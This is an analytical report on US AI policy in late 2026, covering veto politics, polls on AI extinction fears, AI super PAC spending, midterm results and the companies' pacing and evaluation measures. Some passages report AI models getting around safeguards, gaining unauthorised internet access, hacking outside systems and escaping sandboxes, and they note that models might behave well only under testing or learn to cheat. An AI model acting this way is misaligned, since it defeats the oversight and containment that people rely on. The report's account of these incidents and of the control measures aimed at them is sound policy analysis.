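### What Trump's opposition means

Every bill in the table needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, a bill would need 290 votes in the House instead of 218, and 67 in the Senate instead of 60. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021. Supporters of a small AI measure could add their text to a future defence bill. In the last days of a Congress, Trump might not need to veto a bill, because it does not become law if he leaves it unsigned for ten days, not counting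 Sundays, and Congress has adjourned by then.

According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of anything that imposed strict requirements on companies. But Trump also wanted to stop states from regulating AI, which only Congress can do reliably. He might therefore sign a bill that overrode state laws and imposed few requirements on companies, the bargain ARI and its allies feared.

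Some measures do not need Trump's approval. Congress can hold hearings and subpoena companies. Lieu privately suggested that Democrats create a select committee on AI if they won the House. States can keep passing laws, and the EU can enforce its own. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterms could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

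Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump's appointees would carry out the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would decide when to suspend a model and would appoint the official who writes the detailed rules and licenses the verifiers. If that official licensed no verifiers, the largest companies' duty to hire one would never begin.

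## Public opinion and the midterm elections

On 16 September, as the Senate's chances of passing an AI bill before the election faded, Politico published a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. (An American political network that Anthropic backs is also called Public First, but it is a separate organisation.)

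*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a survey in which 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none. The headline overstates the result, because the answers didn't specify probabilities, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could call it moderate without being terrified. The 37% who chose one of the two strongest answers are a better measure of serious alarm.

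The fear was common among Trump's voters, 60% of whom saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. In both groups, 17% chose "almost certain", but if each group had about 700 people, sampling error could hide a real difference of three or four points.

The poll also offered a choice between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. Respondents preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Trump's voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

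Fewer people supported a halt when pollsters also offered a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, gave people four options. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of the public was therefore closer to Amodei's position than to Trump's or that of people who want a pause.

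### Whether people believed the companies

About half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Another poll found that 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Hashim and colleagues cited the poll without saying who paid for it. This omission is serious because a sponsor with a view on AI regulation can choose favourable wording and publish only the results it likes.

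The two results are also hard to reconcile. A larger share of respondents agreed that the executives are right about the danger than that they are sincere. The opposite would be expected, because an executive can sincerely believe in a danger that doesn't exist. The polls sampled different groups and may also have offered different answer choices.

In the poll without a named sponsor, 60% also wanted to slow AI down "even if that means China gets ahead of us". This would be a direct rejection of Trump's main argument, and a survey with a known sponsor gives the finding some support. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the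 government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. However, respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

Believing the warnings did not make people trust the companies. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. People often believe a company when it admits its product is dangerous, since the admission could cost it money, but still want someone else to inspect the product.

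In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### Whether the attacks on effective altruism backfired

Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited the Politico poll. A single poll cannot show growth, and this one was badly timed to detect it because interviews started the day before the Pentagon's first post and ended the day before its second.

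A proper test requires asking similar people the same question before and after 14 September. A few pollsters have repeated their questions. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the two most worried answers. The poll came less than two weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, so the starting figure may already have been higher than usual. YouGov returned to the subject in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Gallup (2026) tracks how many people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

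| Question | Earlier | Later | Problem as a test of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | More than three years between the two figures |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | The same |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | About the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Not about extinction, and six months apart |
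| Gallup: AI will reduce jobs over ten years | 73% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 | Gallup finished before the attacks began |

Forlini was probably right that worry about AI rose in September, although people's expectations for their daily lives had barely changed since March. Two other reports also suggest a rise: YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a survey from 18 to 21 September, and Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), published on 22 September.

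The rise had many possible causes besides the attacks. Coxon's post and Amodei's essay had come out in the week before the attacks, and Trump's "hoax" posts came on the same day as the Pentagon's slogan. Hashim and colleagues report that in the same week, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. Former president Barack Obama wrote that AI's potential impact was "not overhyped". Most Americans are more likely to have heard about some of these events than about effective altruism, the philosophy a Pentagon office had attacked on X.

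In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September that names no sponsor, 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. In the AP-NORC survey about ten days later, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. The differences of 12 points in approval and 15 points in disapproval do not show that opinion shifted after the attacks, because 29% of respondents in the first survey said they were not sure, while hardly anyone in the second gave no opinion.

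None of these pollsters ran an experiment to test whether the attacks changed opinion, so nobody knows whether they backfired, worked or went mostly unnoticed. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by showing the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of respondents and then asking everyone the same questions about AI. Any difference between the halves larger than chance would come from the slogan.

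YouGov found that conservatives were no more worried than in 2023, while liberals' concern had risen by 19 points. These figures are consistent with all three explanations. Trump's message may have kept conservatives calm. Liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump told them not to be. Or the two groups may have diverged long before September, as usually happens when an issue becomes associated with one party.

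*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats in the AP-NORC survey held that view. If the administration was trying to make Republicans comfortable with the speed of AI development, it had not succeeded by the end of September.

### Why a common fear may decide few votes

In early summer, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters. About 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher. By mid-September, AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, about level with crime, according to the pollster David Shor, whom Hashim and colleagues cite.

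People who agree with an alarming statement about AI in a survey may still give the issue little weight when they vote. They may not have thought about it much, or they may believe that a disaster is coming but that no politician can prevent it. They may also be more concerned about rent and medical bills, which they have to pay every month.

Voters who care about AI can base their vote on it only if they see a difference between the candidates. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. In a poll published in April by Fox News (2026) that pressed voters to choose a party, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error.

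Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and 6% of them, or 6,000, rank AI among their top two issues. If two thirds of those already support the candidate whose position on AI they prefer, 2,000 remain. If a quarter of the 2,000 switch to that candidate from the opponent, the margin changes by 1,000 votes, or one percentage point, because the candidate gains 500 votes and the opponent loses 500. That could decide a close race but would not change the result of most others.

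General feelings about AI are an even weaker guide. In a spring poll for NBC News, 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, a worse rating than any other subject in the survey except Iran (The Washington Times, 2026). *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that a July poll by the polling company HarrisX found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable. Opinion is unlikely to have improved that much in four months. More than a quarter of NBC's voters took neither side, compared with 8% of HarrisX's, so the way each pollster asked probably explains much of the gap.

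### Money on both sides

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides of the same elections, although by September the heads of both companies supported pacing.

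Public First's funding gives some support to the complaint that people with ties to effective altruism were paying for the pro-regulation side. The money came from Anthropic, an AI company, rather than from the movement's own organisations, but Anthropic's founders have close ties to the movement. Leading the Future is at least as open to objection, because its donors stood to gain directly from lighter rules.

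The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could show other legislators that writing an AI law might bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and it is not known whether Bores would have won without the advertisements.

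Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. This was not much more than it had spent against Bores alone. Supporting candidates who would win anyway may earn some gratitude, but it doesn't change the result. It also raises the share of a group's candidates who win, so that share is a poor measure of the group's influence.

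### Data centres as a campaign issue

Few candidates made human extinction a main theme. Democrats mostly focused on the cost of living, although Obama and Bernie Sanders wanted their party to talk more about AI. The Republicans Collins and Rogers had departed from Trump's position on AI safety.

Data centres were easier to campaign on because voters can see them and blame them for electricity bills, and local officials can refuse them permits. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March, 49% of adults opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Democrats opposed them by 57% to 17%, and Republicans by 38% to 28%. When Trump attacked communities that refused data centres, he took the less popular side even among Republicans.

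In Colorado, a political committee that Trump had funded attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres, Hashim and colleagues report. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, the most the industry has spent on a competitive race in the general election.

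### Two readings of the November results

Graham lost. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most Republicans that either AI network backed in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

One reading is that voters punished the AI industry and the politicians who sided with it. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says anger over data centres helped Democrats win. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and finds that their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races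 and $28.3 million on the winning side.

The other reading is that this was an ordinary bad midterm for an unpopular president. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. In *Trump and AI*, only 37% of likely voters approved of Trump's job performance. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI as only one of several subjects on which Trump was at odds with voters, along with tariffs and the war with Iran. If Democrats were going to gain seats anyway, super PACs that backed Republicans in close races were going to spend money on losing candidates.

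White's count cannot separate the two. The twelve races were not independent, because a national swing against one party affects all of them at once. Bad luck is therefore harder to rule out than if the races had been independent coin tosses, in which case the industries would have lost nine or more about 7% of the time. The count also combines the AI groups' spending with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which had its own aims.

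Public First's record supports the second reading. The group wanted stronger safeguards, and most of the Republicans it backed in close races also lost. If people had voted mainly on AI regulation, those candidates should have done better than the ones Leading the Future backed. Fortune's tally suggests that being a Republican mattered more. A better test would compare Republicans who campaigned for AI safety with similar Republicans who did not, in districts where Trump had done equally well.

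The ballot measures are the best evidence for the first reading, because voters were deciding about data centres and had no party label to follow. People tend to organise a vote where they already dislike a project, so these places may have been more hostile than average, but 40 out of 41 is still very one-sided. The result shows that many voters did not want data centres near them, though it does not show that they feared AI itself.

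Surveys are therefore better evidence of support for AI safety laws than votes against data centres, since not every such vote shows support for a bill like the FRONTIER Act. In the surveys, large majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but those voters had not yet shown that they would vote out a politician who failed to do so.

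## What the administration and the companies did next, October to December

The one-page White House accord of 29 September called for "four layers of controls and auditing" at each company and, as Basu noted, referred only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". The administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Over the next two months, the companies changed more than the government did, mostly on terms they set themselves.

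### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a federal AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He also chose Scott Kupor to help lead it. Kupor spent years at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders gave $50 million to the super PAC network that wants light regulation.

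Before the appointment, nobody had been formally responsible for coordinating the administration's work on AI safety. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The commission supervises FINRA, the stockbrokers' watchdog that Hassabis and some officials wanted to copy for AI. Clayton therefore knows that model well, but he may not recommend it.

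The task force cannot bind companies without authority from Congress, and two months after the announcement its results were hard to see from outside.

### A change of tone more than of policy

The administration had finished its framework for testing new models in August. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

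It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a foreign government could learn which weaknesses worry American officials. These reasons do not apply to the rules on which models the framework covers or how long a review may take. Without access to those rules, a company cannot tell whether its next model needs a review, and Congress cannot check whether officials treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

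Trump's language softened around the midterms. "I don't mind guardrails," he said in early November, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

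The two November statements are compatible if "guardrails" means promises by companies and the president's own discretion. That is close to what Trump meant in September, when he named a strong president and the Justice Department as the guardrails AI needed. His view of the danger did change, because he now thought AI had bad elements that needed managing and no longer thought all talk of danger was a hoax.

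The accord, the task force and Trump's statements did not require companies to do anything in December that they could have refused to do in August, which suggests that the administration changed its tone rather than its policy. A developer could still legally release a model without asking anyone, and officials could still use export controls to take it off the market, as they did with Fable. The accord and the incident hotline with China may prove useful, but both depend on what companies choose to report.

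The softer tone could still affect Congress. A Republican who votes for an AI safety bill risks less if the president has said he doesn't mind guardrails than if he has called the danger a hoax.

### OpenAI's second pause and its new rules

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that one of OpenAI's internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The pause was OpenAI's second in two months.

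On 29 September, while its strongest models were still paused, OpenAI signed the White House accord and presented new products, including a personal assistant, at its developer conference. During Altman's speech, Basu writes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

In November, OpenAI (2026) described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make a safety case, and OpenAI reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

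Some of these rules address the summer's incidents better than others. A 35-second stop has the same weakness as the kill switch proposed in Congress, because someone must first notice a problem. Cutting off internet access is not enough either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in sandboxes without it. Constant testing of the barriers is more promising, if the models doing the tests report every hole they find. Reviews before internal use may matter most, because neither incident involved a model that OpenAI had already released to the public.

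### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay on pacing, with five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares them with the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill.

| Principle | Amodei's outline | FRONTIER Act |
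|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | A report with each new model, plus quarterly reports from larger developers on models used internally |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and internal training | Yearly audits of larger developers, and emergency suspension of a model |
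| Embedded evaluators | Outside reviewers with access like an employee's | A licensed verifier at the very largest companies |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a much stronger model can help build its successors | No equivalent |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | No equivalent |

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, not something a company either does or doesn't do. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, a model might build its successor, and that successor the next one, without any person understanding the process. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

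To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Because the rule is based on time, regulators would not have to judge how much human involvement is enough. But they would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable and which research improves capabilities. Software that makes training cheaper, for example, would help both safety researchers and the people building the next model.

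Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from going further on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier models, which is almost exactly the reverse of the bill's approach.

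Amodei partly accepted David Sacks's view that lawsuits should keep AI companies careful. He wrote that companies that obey a safety law should still be open to lawsuits if they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone would not be enough.

The outline had little chance of becoming law soon. Trump had declared eleven days earlier that he opposed robust regulation, and the current Congress had five weeks left. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as Democrats prepared to take control, but Trump could still veto their bills.

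### What a 14-day wait achieves

Anthropic adopted a much shorter waiting period without waiting for a law. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 he recommended, and interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race.

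The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control of its models, he argues, six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and that the driver should stop.

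His figure of 84 days overstates the delay, as he acknowledges, because it assumes no progress during the waits. In practice researchers would keep working with the previous model. If a new model made them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model would equal about 11.7 days with the new one. Each wait would therefore delay them by only about 2.3 days, and six waits by 14 days.

| How much faster research is with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
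|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

But a waiting period also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, the cycle can repeat at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, and at most four to six times with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Frontier companies were not close to 26 generations a year in 2026, so Anthropic's 14-day wait would restrain only an extreme acceleration, while the longer wait in Amodei's proposed law would also restrain a much milder one.

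Waiting also gives people time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. Two weeks may be enough to find obvious faults, but is unlikely to be enough to find out whether the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

Häggström mainly objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do too. By late November this had become a wider argument over whether employees and companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander argued against doing so, and Mowshowitz and the AI safety donor Vitalik Buterin criticised his argument. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay it, whatever others do. Anthropic has previously replied to this kind of argument that a less careful company would take its place. Neither side can easily show what a competitor would do, but one company adopting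 the longer wait for a fixed trial period would provide some evidence.

### The delayed model and the paused releases

In one of several voluntary steps, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted this. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Six weeks is also almost half of the 93-day lead over the best open Chinese model that Raschka measured in early December.

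Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior people working on capabilities, to alignment, security and safeguards. It said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, and a company with that many had been less secure than it should have been.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models. The company intends to resume once it has improved its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The pause protects the public from people who would misuse a new model, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because an unreleased model can still escape from the company's computers.

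These steps partly answer Sacks's September dare to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic slowed part of its work, at some disadvantage to itself. But it chose the length of every delay and can end any of them whenever it likes, so there is still a case for an outside check.

### The first report from an outside evaluator

In September Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, which published its findings on 5 November.

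Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it would without AI's help. Around the same time, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public could not check their reasoning. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. They also warned that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

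Anthropic said it had removed information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a fair reason, since publishing ways to do AI research faster would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic, an interested party, chose to hide. A government agency with the right to see the full version could solve much of this problem without helping any competitor.

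Karpf had predicted in September that evaluators inside Anthropic could not be independent. METR's assessment does not settle whether they can be. METR was open about the redactions, which embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic may not have minded the main finding, because investors were about to buy its shares and a doubling in the speed of its research could make it look like a good investment.

OpenAI and the accord's other signatories had promised outside evaluation too, but only voluntarily.

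### The search for a shared limit

The coordinated slowdown that Amodei called for in September had not happened by early December, but the companies had started to discuss how they would measure one.

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

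A company that adopted such a limit on its own would also avoid the antitrust problem, provided it had not first agreed on the limit with its rivals.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

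Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. A limit on loss alone would have treated them the same. It would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat. Companies could look for better training methods while the limit was in place, and their models might then improve suddenly when it rose.

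Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both set their threshold at 10²⁶ training calculations. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than that, and many took far fewer. One larger model would bring Anthropic under these laws, but a competitor could now reach the frontier without ever being covered.

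Anthropic had suggested three other measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Lorica also thinks the first two deserve at least as much attention as models' performance. They are closer to what worries people about recursive self-improvement. They are also easier for a company to present favourably than a test score is, so they need outside evaluators more.

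### Whether development slowed

The available data show no slowdown by early December. On 20 November METR's researchers reported that public models were improving rapidly at the abilities most relevant to AI research, and that these abilities had become harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Much of that fall came before September, so it is weak evidence about whether the September promises had any effect.

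Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model available to the public. Anthropic's best models therefore kept improving after Amodei's September essay, but its pause on releases made the progress harder for outsiders to see. Public rankings could soon suggest a slowdown that is not happening inside the companies.

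It is too early to judge the effect of the delay to Anthropic's next model, which would show in the models of 2027. Even then, whether Anthropic has slowed down will depend on what its pace is compared with. If AI has doubled the speed of its research, a year with six weeks lost would still produce as much progress in 46 weeks as used to take 92. Anthropic would be slower than it could have been but much faster than before. Altman had described pacing in those terms in September, though people who heard "slowdown" may have expected something else.

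On 29 November, Constantin notes, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the recent jump in its Gemini models. The next day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. If one of the three leading companies did not accept such a limit, the limit would mostly change which company is ahead.

### Anthropic after the campaign

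Despite the September attacks on him, Amodei dined with Trump and signed the accord at the White House before the end of the month. In his November essay he praised the administration's steps towards a hotline with China and used the accord to support his case for embedded evaluators.

The improvement had limits. The Pentagon still excluded Claude, and in late November Anthropic was waiting to learn whether the full D.C. Circuit would rehear the case. Amodei still wanted tighter export controls and backed three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

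In November, Axios gave Anthropic's critics more material by reporting that some of the company's employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, Lotz writes. If Axios described the employees' views correctly, many voters would find those views nearly as disturbing as the September memo's charge about machine minds.

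None of this prevented the share sale. Anthropic's shares, sold at $83 each, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026) in a record-breaking debut. The price dipped below $83 the following week, then rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the delay.

The rise suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious threat to the business, though one morning's trading is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Investors might react differently to a year's delay, or to a 90-day wait that OpenAI and Google refused to match. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh safety against profit, but they now also have to defend that choice to public shareholders.
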